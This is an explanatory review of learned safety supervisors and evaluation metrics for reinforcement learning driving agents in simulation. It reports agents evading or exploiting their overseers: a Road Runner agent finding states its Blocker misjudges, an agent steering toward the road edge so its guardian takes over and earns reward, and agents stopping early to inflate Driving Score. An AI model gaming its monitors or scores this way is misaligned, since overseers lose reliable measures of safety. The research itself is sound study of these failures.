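# Evaluating Learned Safety Supervisors for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Driving Simulation

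## What a learned safety supervisor is and how it is tested

A learned safety supervisor is a trained model that monitors a reinforcement learning agent and intervenes when it predicts that an action is dangerous. It can block the action, replace it with another, or add a penalty that discourages the agent from choosing it again. Researchers have tested such supervisors on video games, robot arms and simulated cars. For driving, most of the evidence comes from simulators, where researchers compare how often a car crashes with and without the supervisor.

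Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation (its speed, its lane, the cars nearby) and picks an action such as braking or steering left. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps each observation to an action. After each action the simulator returns a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward per episode. An episode is one simulated drive, which ends at a crash, a goal or a time limit. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, for example, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) rewarded their agent for progress along the road towards its destination and added 20 points on arrival. They logged a separate cost of one point whenever the car hit a vehicle, a cone or a warning triangle.

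Crashes are part of this process. An untrained agent acts more or less at random and has no information that a collision is bad until it has had one. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) explains that a "model-free" agent, which builds no predictive model of the world, avoids a catastrophic action only after trying it or something like it. Training does not remove the problem. A reward for progress can also favour speed, and *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that learns to drive fast to reach its goal sooner and so endangers pedestrians. In the tests of Peng and colleagues, one agent whose reward included a deduction for every collision still had an average cost of 8.68 per drive after training.

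### One decision, step by step

The supervisor sits between the agent and the car's controls. At each time step, the agent observes the state and proposes an action. The supervisor takes in the state, usually together with the proposed action, and computes a danger score. If the score is above a threshold, the supervisor intervenes and the car executes a fallback, such as emergency braking. Otherwise, the car executes the agent's action.

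In *An Evaluation of “Crash Prediction Networks” (CPN) for Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Nair, Shafaei and colleagues describe a supervisor of this form for a simulated car. Three cameras on the bonnet supply images, which the system shrinks to 84 by 84 pixels and feeds to a neural network along with the proposed action. An output above 0.6 means "unsafe" and triggers a fail-safe mode, such as pulling over to the shoulder or handing control to a human driver. Nair and colleagues tested only the classification and left the fail-safe mode for others to design.

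A low threshold stops more dangerous actions but also more harmless ones, which count as false alarms. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it gradually until the agent can learn its task.

The simplest fallback is one fixed action for every emergency. In highway-merging experiments, *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses whichever available action has the lowest predicted proximity risk. Its supervisor is a hand-written rule about the distance to other vehicles, not a learned model. More elaborate systems train a second policy solely to get out of danger.

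### Learning from a human overseer

One way to build a supervisor is to train a classifier on situations or actions that a person has labeled safe or unsafe. Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016) did this for the racing game *Assetto Corsa* in *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*. A human instructor deliberately alternated between driving normally and driving on or over the edge of the road, and a "safety network" learned to classify screen images as one or the other. While the agent was learning to steer, a safer policy trained to imitate human driving took control whenever the network's output fell below a threshold.

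In the first three epochs of training (an epoch was 15,000 frames), the agent had 47 accidents per epoch with the safety network and 67 without. Over the last stretch, epochs 39 to 120, it had 23.3 per epoch with the network and 44.5 without. These accidents happened during training, on an empty track at a fixed 50 km/h. By the final epochs, both agents could complete tracks without an accident.

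The following year Saunders and colleagues published the experiment that later work cites most often for this design. They used Atari video games, a standard test bed for reinforcement learning, and defined catastrophic outcomes for each game. The agent must not move its paddle near the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shoot its own defensive barriers in *Space Invaders*, or lose a life on the first level of *Road Runner*. One of the researchers oversaw a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours and blocked each catastrophic action before it took effect. The agent received a penalty for every blocked action. The researchers then trained an image classifier, the "Blocker", to imitate the overseer's decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

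In *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, the supervised agent caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well, whereas an agent with no oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game. The *Pong* Blocker also worked on agents other than the one it had learned from, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

A comparison agent that received the penalties without the blocking never stopped causing catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting. Once an agent has learned to avoid an action, it no longer encounters examples of the outcome, and it gradually forgets what it learned as training continues. They checked this explanation in *Pong* by counting the catastrophes that a supervised agent attempted. The agent attempted 0.012 per episode while it was still learning, 0.003 with learning switched off, and none once they also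 removed the randomness from its choices.

The Blocker was less successful in *Road Runner*, where agents can learn to earn points by dying at the right moment and replaying the easy first level. An early version worked for 16 million frames. Then the agent found that it could wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, which looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and its death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the 20,000 training labels and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 with no oversight. An agent that gains from a forbidden outcome is in effect searching for situations the supervisor misjudges, and a long training run gives it millions of attempts. *Trial without Error*, a three-page conference version by Saunders, Sastry and colleagues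 (2018), reports only the successes, in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*.

Human labour is the other limit. Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. In *Pong* these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to a little over four hours. An agent that already avoided most catastrophes, attempting one in 100,000 observations, would have required 110 days. The arithmetic is awkward for driving: the better the agent already drives, the longer a person must watch to collect examples of its mistakes.

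Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, reduced the labelling work by having the human watch a planner that chose actions using a learned model of the environment. After 1,000 labelled steps, their Blocker was right in 89% of held-out cases, compared with 78% for one trained on labels from an ordinary agent. The environments were small grid worlds, far simpler than a road.

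### Estimating the risk of a future violation

A risk critic needs no human verdict on each action. It learns from records of what happened next. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, define the quantity their critic estimates as

$$Q^{\pi}_{\text{risk}}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[c_0+\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,c_1+\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{2}\,c_2+\cdots\big]=c_0+\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,(1-c_0)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[Q^{\pi}_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big]$$

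The symbols mean the following:

- $s$ is the present state, and $a$ is the action under consideration; $s'$ and $a'$ are the state and action one time step later.
- $c_0$ is 1 if the present state violates the safety constraint (a collision, for instance) and 0 if it does not; $c_1$, $c_2$ and so on are the same for the time steps that follow.
- $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of a violation for every step that it lies in the future.
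- $\pi$ is the policy that chooses the later actions, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over everything that may happen under it.

The policy $\pi$ in *Recovery RL* is the agent and its fallback acting together. The score therefore measures how dangerous an action is, assuming the supervisor stays on afterwards.

An episode ends at the first violation, so at most one $c$ in the sum equals 1. If $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is exactly 1, the score is the probability of a violation now or later. With a smaller value, the score also depends on how soon the violation would happen. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.9$, for example, a collision that is certain to happen in ten steps scores $0.9^{10}$, about 0.35, the same as a 39% chance of a collision at the next step. A threshold on such a score is therefore not a limit on the probability of a crash.

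The second half of the equation is the basis for training the critic. The score is 1 if the present state is already a violation, and otherwise it is the discounted average score of the next step. The critic can therefore learn from single recorded steps. Training repeatedly moves its estimate for one step towards the value implied by its estimate for the next.

The system compares the critic's score for a proposed action with a limit, $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$. If the score is at or below the limit, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise a "recovery policy" takes over, which is a second learned policy trained to lower the critic's score. Thananjeyan and colleagues pretrained both the critic and the recovery policy on recordings of deliberate violations, which they made in the navigation tasks by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. The system performed much worse without this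 pretraining.

The evaluation covered simulated navigation and object-handling tasks and a surgical robot, but no driving tasks. The method achieved between 2 and 20 times as many task successes per violation as the next best method in simulation, and three times as many on the robot. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when the remaining violations occurred, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy had failed to prevent the violation.

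Later systems keep the critic but change the components around it. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a "latent safety filter" for robots that use camera images. A learned model predicts how the scene will change after the proposed action, and a value function measures how close the predicted scene is to unavoidable failure. The filter uses the sign of that value to judge whether the action is acceptable, so the threshold is zero.

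The system in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the probability of each choice by the estimated probability that the choice is safe, then rescales the results to add up to one. It does not use a threshold, and dangerous choices become less likely but remain possible. Suppose an agent would accelerate with probability 0.8 and brake with probability 0.2, and the estimated probabilities of safety are 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.08 and 0.18, so after rescaling the agent accelerates with probability 0.31 and brakes with probability 0.69.

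In their work, the agent chooses between whole manoeuvres, such as driving on to the next intersection. A learned critic scores each manoeuvre, building on hand-written rules that score each step. On one grid map of a town, a critic that learned alongside the agent reduced safety violations during training by 87% compared with the same kind of agent without the supervisor. The experiment assumed that the rules were correct and the sensors free of noise.

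### Predicting a crash

A crash predictor is a classifier that predicts whether the car will crash from what it is doing now. Its labels come from finished drives, with no human overseer. Nair and colleagues let a reinforcement learning agent drive around simulated towns and recorded the camera images, the agent's actions and whether a collision followed. Their training set held 12,000 safe images and 6,000 unsafe ones, a far higher share of crashes than real roads produce. They limited the task to crashes that a last-moment correction can still prevent. Saunders and colleagues had set the same limit in their work on games and noted that only some car accidents can be prevented this way. For example, a car that enters a bend much too fast may have no safe action left by the time the danger is visible.

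Some predictors monitor the agent rather than the road. Zolfagharian and colleagues use the agent's Q-values, which rank its possible actions by expected reward. Their method rounds each Q-value up to a multiple of a chosen width, so with a width of 1, 7.2 and 7.9 both become 8. It treats two states as the same if all their rounded values match. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, then uses the states seen so far to estimate how likely the episode is to end in a violation. The method does not need the agent's internal weights or training data, but it applies only to agents that compute Q-values and choose from a fixed list of actions. *EvoEye* (2026) applies a similar idea to driving software made of several modules, using their internal signals to predict whether the car will collide within a set number of seconds.

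These predictors raise an alarm and leave the response to another component. They are also trained on data from particular agents, and a different agent may crash in different ways. Nair and colleagues expect that one could easily swap in another driving agent. The *Pong* result partly supports this, but *Road Runner* gives a reason for doubt, because the same agent began to fail in new ways as it continued learning.

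### Supervision while driving and supervision during training

A supervisor may act while the finished agent drives or only while the agent learns. *Beyond Safe Execution* (2026) distinguishes methods that protect the car during execution from methods that use interventions to teach the agent safer habits, in some cases so that it needs no correction afterwards. Many supervisors act both during and after training. The Blocker, for example, protected the agent throughout its training and was meant to stay in place permanently.

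Peng and colleagues' system acts only during training. Its "guardian" consists of an expert driving policy, trained beforehand, and a switch that lets the expert take over whenever the agent picks an action the expert would be very unlikely to choose. For testing, the researchers removed the guardian and let the agent drive alone. It reached its destination in 85% of drives, with an average cost of 0.56 per drive. These figures measure how well the agent drives after training with the guardian, not how well the guardian would perform as a runtime supervisor.

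Peng and colleagues also showed how much an agent's performance with a guardian can differ from its performance alone. They normally penalised the agent for causing interventions. When they dropped that penalty, the agent learned to head straight for the edge of the road, because the guardian would then take over and earn the reward for it. Together, the agent and guardian would have looked competent during training, but the agent never reached its destination when tested alone.

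At the other extreme, the hand-written distance rule in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* acts only at runtime. The agent is already trained, its policy stays fixed, and the rule changes only the action the car executes. Any difference in behaviour therefore comes from the supervisor.

### The simulators and the usual experiment

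Four kinds of simulation recur in this literature. CARLA is an open-source simulator that renders towns and highways in 3D, with pedestrians, traffic lights and weather, and simulates cameras and other sensors. MetaDrive can generate unlimited new road layouts, and Peng and colleagues chose it over CARLA, whose maps are fixed, because they wanted to train on 100 scenes and test on 50 others. The much simpler highway-env offers short decision tasks. HighwayEnv's *Environments* lists ten, including merging from an on-ramp and crossing an intersection without signals. Other experiments replay drives that the driverless-taxi company Waymo recorded on public roads, with the agent controlling one car. In the simplest form of replay, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever that car does.

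Researchers typically train the agent and the supervisor first, often several times because results vary with the random choices made in training. They then freeze both, so that neither changes during the test. The agent drives many episodes alone and many with the supervisor active, preferably from the same starting conditions. For each set of episodes, the researchers divide the number of crashes by the amount of driving, measured in episodes, kilometres or hours.

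Even when two drives start under identical conditions, they diverge once the supervisor brakes, and the supervised car may never meet the situation in which the unsupervised agent crashed. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, worked around this in tests of a neural-network driver and a non-learned monitor that checked for obstacles with a laser scanner. They saved the driver at several stages of its training and sent each version on the same set of trips without the monitor, recording every action until the car crashed or arrived. Then they replayed each recording with the monitor on, but let its alarms trigger the brakes only from two seconds before the recorded crash. Each success is therefore a particular crash that the monitor prevented, so the test directly measures the monitor's coverage, the share of the driver's crashes that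 it prevents. Terrosi and colleagues acknowledge that, in such a test, a false alarm cannot make the car brake hard in moving traffic and get hit from behind.

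## What counts as a failure, and how failure rates are calculated

When a supervisor changes how far the car drives, collision rates per episode, per kilometre and per hour can disagree, so that one rises while another falls. Researchers also add up safety costs over a drive, count near misses, record how many routes the car completes, or combine progress and penalties into a single score.

### Collisions per episode, per kilometre and per hour

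Suppose an agent without a supervisor crashes 10 times in 100 episodes and covers 80 km. With a supervisor, it crashes 6 times in 100 episodes and covers 30 km.

| | Without supervisor | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per episode | 10% | 6% |
| Crashes per kilometre | 0.125 | 0.2 |
| Kilometres per episode | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The rate per episode falls by 40%, while the rate per kilometre rises by 60%. Distance accounts for the difference:

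$$\frac{\text{crashes}}{\text{episode}}=\frac{\text{crashes}}{\text{kilometre}}\times\frac{\text{kilometres}}{\text{episode}}$$

Multiplying the crash rate by the average drive length gives 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.10 crashes per drive without the supervisor and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 with it. The supervised car crashes in fewer drives only because its drives are much shorter.

A supervisor can produce such figures by braking for a hazard and never letting the car move again. The car stands still until the time limit, and the episode counts as crash-free. The crash rate per hour is misleading too, because waiting counts as driving time. If both sets of episodes took five hours, the rate would fall from 2 crashes per hour to 1.2.

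Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found this flaw in the passenger comfort measure of Bench2Drive, a widely used CARLA benchmark of 220 short routes with one difficult situation in each. The measure splits every drive into one-second segments and calculates the share that are comfortable. A stationary car counts as comfortable in every segment. Across eight driving models, those that spent more time standing still tended to score higher on comfort, with a correlation of 0.97. After the researchers corrected several coding errors and scored stretches of road instead of one-second segments, the correlation fell to 0.06.

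A crash rate per kilometre is undefined for a car that never moves, and it can rise even when the car has become no more dangerous. If the hazard comes early in each route, a car that stops there misses the easy road beyond, where it would have added kilometres without crashing. The clearest pair of measures is therefore the crash rate per episode and route completion, the share of the planned distance that the car covers. If every route in the example were 1 km long, crashes would fall from 10% of episodes to 6%, but completion would fall from 80% to 30%.

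Even without a supervisor, a safer agent can make less progress. In Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), *PlanT 2.0*, the reinforcement learning agent CaRL had a pedestrian collision figure of 0.01 on routes of about 1.5 km, compared with 0.03 for PlanT 2.0, an agent that learned by imitating a rule-based driver. But CaRL completed 82% of the distance, compared with 98.8% for PlanT 2.0.

### Safety costs and budgets

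Reinforcement learning researchers who log a cost, as Peng and colleagues did, often add it up over an episode and compare the total with a budget. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) defines the violation rate as the share of training episodes whose total exceeds the budget. If each crash adds one point to the cost and the budget is zero, the violation rate is the share of episodes with a crash. If the budget is five points, a car could hit five traffic cones in every episode and still have a violation rate of zero.

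The violation rate also leaves out how far an episode exceeds its budget. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two methods on a simulated task called Ant. One exceeded its budget in 18.4% of episodes, about half as often as the other, at 35.6%. But when it did, it went over by 12 points on average, about twice as much as the other method's 6. Multiplying the violation rate by the average excess gives about 2.2 points per episode for both.

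*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) points out that the total cost can be the same for a few severe events as for many mild ones. It proposes measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe time steps in each episode, averaged over episodes. This separates a prolonged violation from scattered ones, but it doesn't measure how hard a car hits something, since a single violent impact may last one time step.

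### Near misses

Crashes are rare for a competent agent, so researchers also count events that nearly became crashes. The most common measure is time to collision, the time until the car would hit the vehicle ahead if both kept their present speeds:

$$\text{TTC}(t)=\frac{x_V(t)-x_E(t)}{v_E(t)-v_V(t)}$$

Here $x_E$ and $v_E$ are the position and speed of the car under test, and $x_V$ and $v_V$ are those of the vehicle ahead. The formula applies only while the car is closing in on that vehicle. A car moving at 15 m/s, 20 m behind one moving at 10 m/s, has a time to collision of 4 seconds. *AgentDrive* (2026) takes the lowest value in each episode and uses thresholds of 0.5 seconds for an unsafe event and 1.0 second for a near miss.

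Researchers disagree about which values indicate danger, except when the values are very low. According to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), many events below 1.5 seconds end safely, and the link between near misses and crashes varies with the setting and the threshold. The measure is useful for ranking situations by severity but unreliable for estimating how many crashes to expect.

The formula can also miss danger altogether, because it covers only a vehicle ahead. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) sent driving agents through a narrowing gap between roadside objects. Three of the agents made 42 passes without contact, but in 15 of those passes the car cleared a barrier by less than 13 cm, the allowance for its wing mirrors. Those 15 drives still scored 86 to 97 out of 100 on CARLA's standard scale.

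Near misses are an especially weak test of a supervisor that brakes whenever time to collision gets low, because that braking makes low values rarer almost automatically. Crashes may not become rarer, particularly if the sudden braking surprises the driver behind.

### Route success and driving scores

One of Bench2Drive's two headline measures is the success rate, the share of routes that the car completes without an infraction, such as a collision or running a red light. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) gives the official exception, which is that driving too slowly does not disqualify a route.

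Driving Score gives partial credit. For each route, the software multiplies the percentage completed by a penalty factor for every infraction, then averages the results over all routes:

$$\text{Driving Score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\prod_{j} p_{ij}$$

$R_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ completed, and each $p_{ij}$ is the factor for one infraction on that route. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) lists a factor of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.60 for hitting a vehicle. A car that hits another vehicle and then finishes the route scores 60, which is higher than the maximum of 50 for a car that stops halfway without touching anything.

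On long routes, the multiplication has the opposite effect and makes stopping profitable. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out why. Let $L$ be the route length in kilometres, $x$ the fraction the car drives, and $I$ the average penalty factor for one kilometre of its driving. The expected score is then

$$\text{DS}(x)=100\,x\,I^{xL}$$

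The first part grows steadily with distance while the second shrinks exponentially, so the score peaks at $x=-1/(L\ln I)$. For their own agent, with $L$ = 10.295 and $I$ = 0.43, the peak came at 11.5% of the route, or 1.18 km. Programming the agent to stop after 1.5 km raised its Driving Score from 0.96 to 5.10, although its route completion fell from 68.5% to 11.5% and it drove no better.

Competitors had discovered the same trick. The organisers of the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving agents, changed the formula in March 2025 to remove the incentive. Under CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty factor for a route is

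$$P=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is the weight of that type. If an agent commits infractions at a constant rate, with a total weight of $k$ per kilometre, its score is $100x/(1+kLx)$. This always increases with $x$, so stopping early no longer pays. Bench2Drive kept the multiplied penalties.

### A guard that can only slow the car

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example of a supervisor whose benefit depends on how it is measured. The supervisor, called a "guard", applies five hand-written rules to radar readings and to information from the agent's own neural network, including detected objects, a map of the surroundings and the planned path, so it is only partly learned. The agent, TransFuser v6 (TFv6), learned by imitating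 a rule-based driver rather than by reinforcement learning. The results are therefore useful here for what they show about measurement, not as evidence of how well learned supervisors work.

The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering too sharply at speed. Most of them rest on the highest speed from which the car can still stop:

$$v_{\text{stop}}=\sqrt{2\,a\,d}$$

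where $d$ is the distance to the hazard and $a$ is the braking rate. With 10 m to spare and braking at 5 m/s², for instance, the limit is 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. The guard compares the car's speed with this limit and converts the difference into a cap on the throttle or a demand to brake. The obstacle rule also allows for the movement of the vehicle ahead and the delay before the brakes respond. It ignores objects outside a corridor around the planned path, so that parked cars at the kerb do not trigger it.

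At each time step, the guard executes the permitted command closest to the one the agent proposed. It can slow the car or limit its steering, but it cannot plan a way around an obstacle.

The main test used *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a benchmark of 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. One route in each pair contains a familiar hazard. The other has the same road and traffic but changes the hazard, for example by replacing a pedestrian with an animal. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran each route three times with the guard and took the results without the guard from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

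| | Familiar routes, no guard | Familiar routes, guard | Unfamiliar routes, no guard | Unfamiliar routes, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving Score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Harmonic mean of the two | 91.7 | 89.4 | 74.8 | 80.6 |

On unfamiliar routes, the success rate rose by 10.6 percentage points, or 15.0% in relative terms, and Driving Score rose by 0.6%. Both fell slightly on familiar routes and in a secondary test on Bench2Drive, where Driving Score went from 94.5 to 89 and the success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%. The 99.0% baseline is doubtful because when Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran TFv6 on Bench2Drive themselves, they obtained almost the same Driving Score, 94.47, but a success rate of only 85.91%.

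The counts of individual infractions are more informative than any of the scores. Pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, collisions with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%, and collisions with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. The paper's headline figure, a reduction in collisions of "up to 53%", is for pedestrian collisions and means about 9 collisions instead of 19 over 300 drives. But infractions for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% of routes to 92.0%, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points.

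### Whether the score was at fault

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues attribute the small gain in Driving Score to the score itself. They argue that it penalises a stalled car about as much as a collision, so replacing one with the other barely changes the total. They want benchmarks to classify cautious stops and crashes separately.

Bulat and colleagues' experiments with the same agent, without the guard, partly support them. In one test, two parked cars gradually closed off a road. When the gap was too narrow to pass, an agent that always drove on and hit the cars averaged a Driving Score of 52.2, while the agents that stopped every time, including TFv6, averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. Here the score ranked hitting a parked car above stopping, which makes it a poor measure of safety. The ranking was not consistent, however, as another agent that always drove on averaged only 36.1.

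The success rate does not distinguish a timeout from a pedestrian collision, since each counts as one failed route. Driving Score gives them different penalties. CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* sets the penalty factor at 0.7 for a scenario timeout, which is milder than the 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian.

The success rate also misses most of the slowdown caused by the guard. Since 81.3% of guarded drives on unfamiliar routes succeeded and 92.0% involved driving too slowly, at least 73% must have done both. Driving Score appears to reflect this slowdown. If every successful drive had scored 100, the average would have been at least 81.3, but it was 80.0. Some successful drives must have lost points, and slow driving is the only infraction that the official success criterion allows. Part of the gap between the 15.0% gain and the 0.6% gain therefore reflects a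 real loss of progress.

This inference is needed because benchmarks differ on whether slow driving lowers the score. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* describes one version of the scoring rules that deducts points for slow driving and another, Bench2Drive's own, that reports speed separately. *Fail2Drive* states that it follows Bench2Drive, but several agents in its published results have a success rate above their Driving Score, which would be impossible if slow driving did not lower the score.

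Stopping is also not always cautious. A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's internal data succeeded on 95.3% of the unfamiliar routes in *Fail2Drive*, so a safe way to complete them nearly always existed. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues illustrate one case in which the agent planned a path into the oncoming lane and the guard kept the car stopped until time ran out. This was better than a head-on collision, but on a real road, a car stranded in traffic blocks other people and may be hit from behind.

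Whether stopping was right depends on whether the car could have passed, so Bulat and colleagues label each gap passable or blocked in advance. They then average the share of passable gaps that the agent gets through without contact and the share of blocked gaps at which it stops. An agent that always stops scores 0.5. TFv6 scored 0.60 over three sets of tests that also included waiting for a gap in oncoming traffic. Between the parked cars, it stopped at every blocked gap, but it also stopped in 8 of 24 attempts at passable ones. In a separate test with clutter at the roadside, it stopped instead of passing in 20 of 36 runs, including some with nothing in its lane.

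### Severity and fault

In CARLA's scoring rules, the penalty for a collision depends on what the car hits, not on the speed of the impact. Under version 2.1, hitting a pedestrian halves the score for the route whether the car was moving at walking pace or at 50 km/h. A supervisor that brakes too late to avoid a crash may still slow the car enough to turn a fatal impact into a minor one, but the collision count will show no improvement. Recording the speed at impact would capture that benefit.

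The rules also count a collision regardless of who caused it. Zimmerlin and colleagues describe a drive in which their agent hit a vehicle and stopped, and a pedestrian then walked into the stationary car. They list this as a second collision by the agent. In a simple replay of recorded traffic, the car behind may hit a supervised car that has braked, whereas a human driver would have slowed down.

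However, excluding every collision that another road user caused would hide weaknesses. In one *Fail2Drive* scenario, an emergency vehicle takes the right of way from the car under test. When Gerstenecker and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary car, two of the agents crashed noticeably more often, apparently because they had learned that only emergency vehicles do this. The other driver would be to blame, but a careful human would often have avoided the crash. A test of a supervisor needs both the total number of collisions and the number that were the car's fault, because unnecessary braking can cause rear-end collisions for which the following driver would usually take the blame.

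## What the supervised agent is compared with

A supervised agent's crash rate is hard to interpret without the crash rate of another system, called the baseline, for comparison. A poor choice of baseline can make a modest improvement look large. Researchers can choose from six main kinds of baseline.

| Baseline | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| The same trained agent with the supervisor switched off | The supervisor's effect while the car drives |
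| An agent trained without the supervisor | The supervisor's effect on training, plus its effect while driving if it stays on in the test |
| A constrained learner with no supervisor | Whether a separate supervisor is better than a safer training method |
| A hand-written supervisor | Whether a learned supervisor improves on simple rules |
| A trivial supervisor, which is always cautious or intervenes at random equally often | Whether the supervisor picks the right moments |
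| Human drivers | How the whole system compares with ordinary driving |

A constrained learner is a reinforcement learning agent trained to keep its average safety cost below a limit. The training algorithm usually does this by raising the penalty for violations until the average cost falls below the limit.

### Relative and absolute reductions

Let $r_b$ be the baseline's failure rate and $r_s$ the supervised agent's. Papers usually headline the relative reduction:

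$$\text{relative reduction}=1-\frac{r_s}{r_b}\qquad\qquad \text{absolute reduction}=r_b-r_s$$

A supervised agent's measured improvement depends on the baseline as well as on how the agent drives. If the agent crashes in 5% of drives, its crash rate is half that of a baseline that crashes in 10%, but a tenth that of a baseline that crashes in 50%.

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, tested several baselines side by side in CARLA. Their agent chooses between speeding up, holding its speed, slowing down and changing lane. In both training and testing, a hand-written rule excludes any action that would leave too little stopping distance. If the agent's first choice is unsafe, the system uses other networks trained on shorter lists of actions. The full system crashed in 7.1% of drives in the adversarial two-lane test, where cars in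 the next lane sometimes forced their way in front.

| Baseline | Drives with a crash | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 95.0% | 92.5% | 87.9 |
| Constrained learner | 62.1% | 88.6% | 55.0 |
| Hand-written check on each action | 62.0% | 88.5% | 54.9 |
| Rule-based driver that takes over in danger | 21.9% | 67.6% | 14.8 |
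| Hand-written check plus the new system's lane rules | 12.5% | 43.2% | 5.4 |

The same system yields a reduction of 92.5% or 43.2%, depending on the baseline. The strongest baseline includes one of the new system's components, so the 43.2% figure measures only what the other components add.

A weak baseline also increases the absolute reduction, but this figure reflects how common crashes were with the plain agent. The plain agent crashed in 91.4% of drives in ordinary two-lane traffic and 2.7% when merging from an on-ramp, while Yan and colleagues' system had no crashes in either setting. The relative reduction is 100% in both cases, but the absolute reductions are 91.4 and 2.7 points. The absolute reduction is not enough on its own either, since a five-point fall is a much larger improvement from 6% than from 95%. If a paper reports the crash rates of both agents, readers can calculate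 both reductions.

More elaborate baselines are not always stronger. In the merging test, the constrained learner crashed in 42.9% of drives and the agent with the rule-based takeover in 51.8%, compared with 2.7% for the plain agent. The takeover did help the car complete the merge, raising the completion rate to 89.3% from the plain agent's 59.3%. A paper with only the takeover as its baseline would have reported a very large safety gain on a task where plain reinforcement learning rarely crashed.

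### The same agent with the supervisor switched off

Switching the supervisor off and changing nothing else isolates its effect at runtime. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* tests its Constraint Projection Safety Shield (CPSS), the hand-written distance rule described earlier, this way. "Shield" is a common name for a supervisor that blocks unsafe actions. The agent is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that picks the action with the highest expected reward.

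CPSS compares the safety cost of each proposed action with a limit that changes as the drive goes on:

$$\tau_t=\frac{B-C_t}{T-t+\epsilon}\;g(d_t,\Delta_t)$$

$B$ is the safety budget for the whole episode, $C_t$ is the cost so far, and $T-t$ is the number of time steps left. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The factor $g$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks when traffic is dense ($d_t$) or its density has just changed ($\Delta_t$). For example, with 6 points of budget and 30 steps left, the limit is 0.2 per step in light traffic, and 0.1 if dense traffic reduces $g$ to 0.5.

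The test covered four highway-env tasks, each under four traffic conditions that ranged from stable to highly changeable.

| Task | Collision rate, DQN alone | Collision rate, DQN with CPSS | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.1119 | 0.0120 | 89.3% |
| Highway | 0.0855 | 0.0051 | 94.1% |
| Intersection | 0.0450 | 0.0073 | 83.8% |
| Racetrack | 0.0863 | 0.0032 | 96.3% |
| Average | 0.0822 | 0.0069 | 91.6% |

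The absolute reduction is 0.0753, or about 7.5 collisions per 100 episodes if the rate is per episode, which the paper does not specify.

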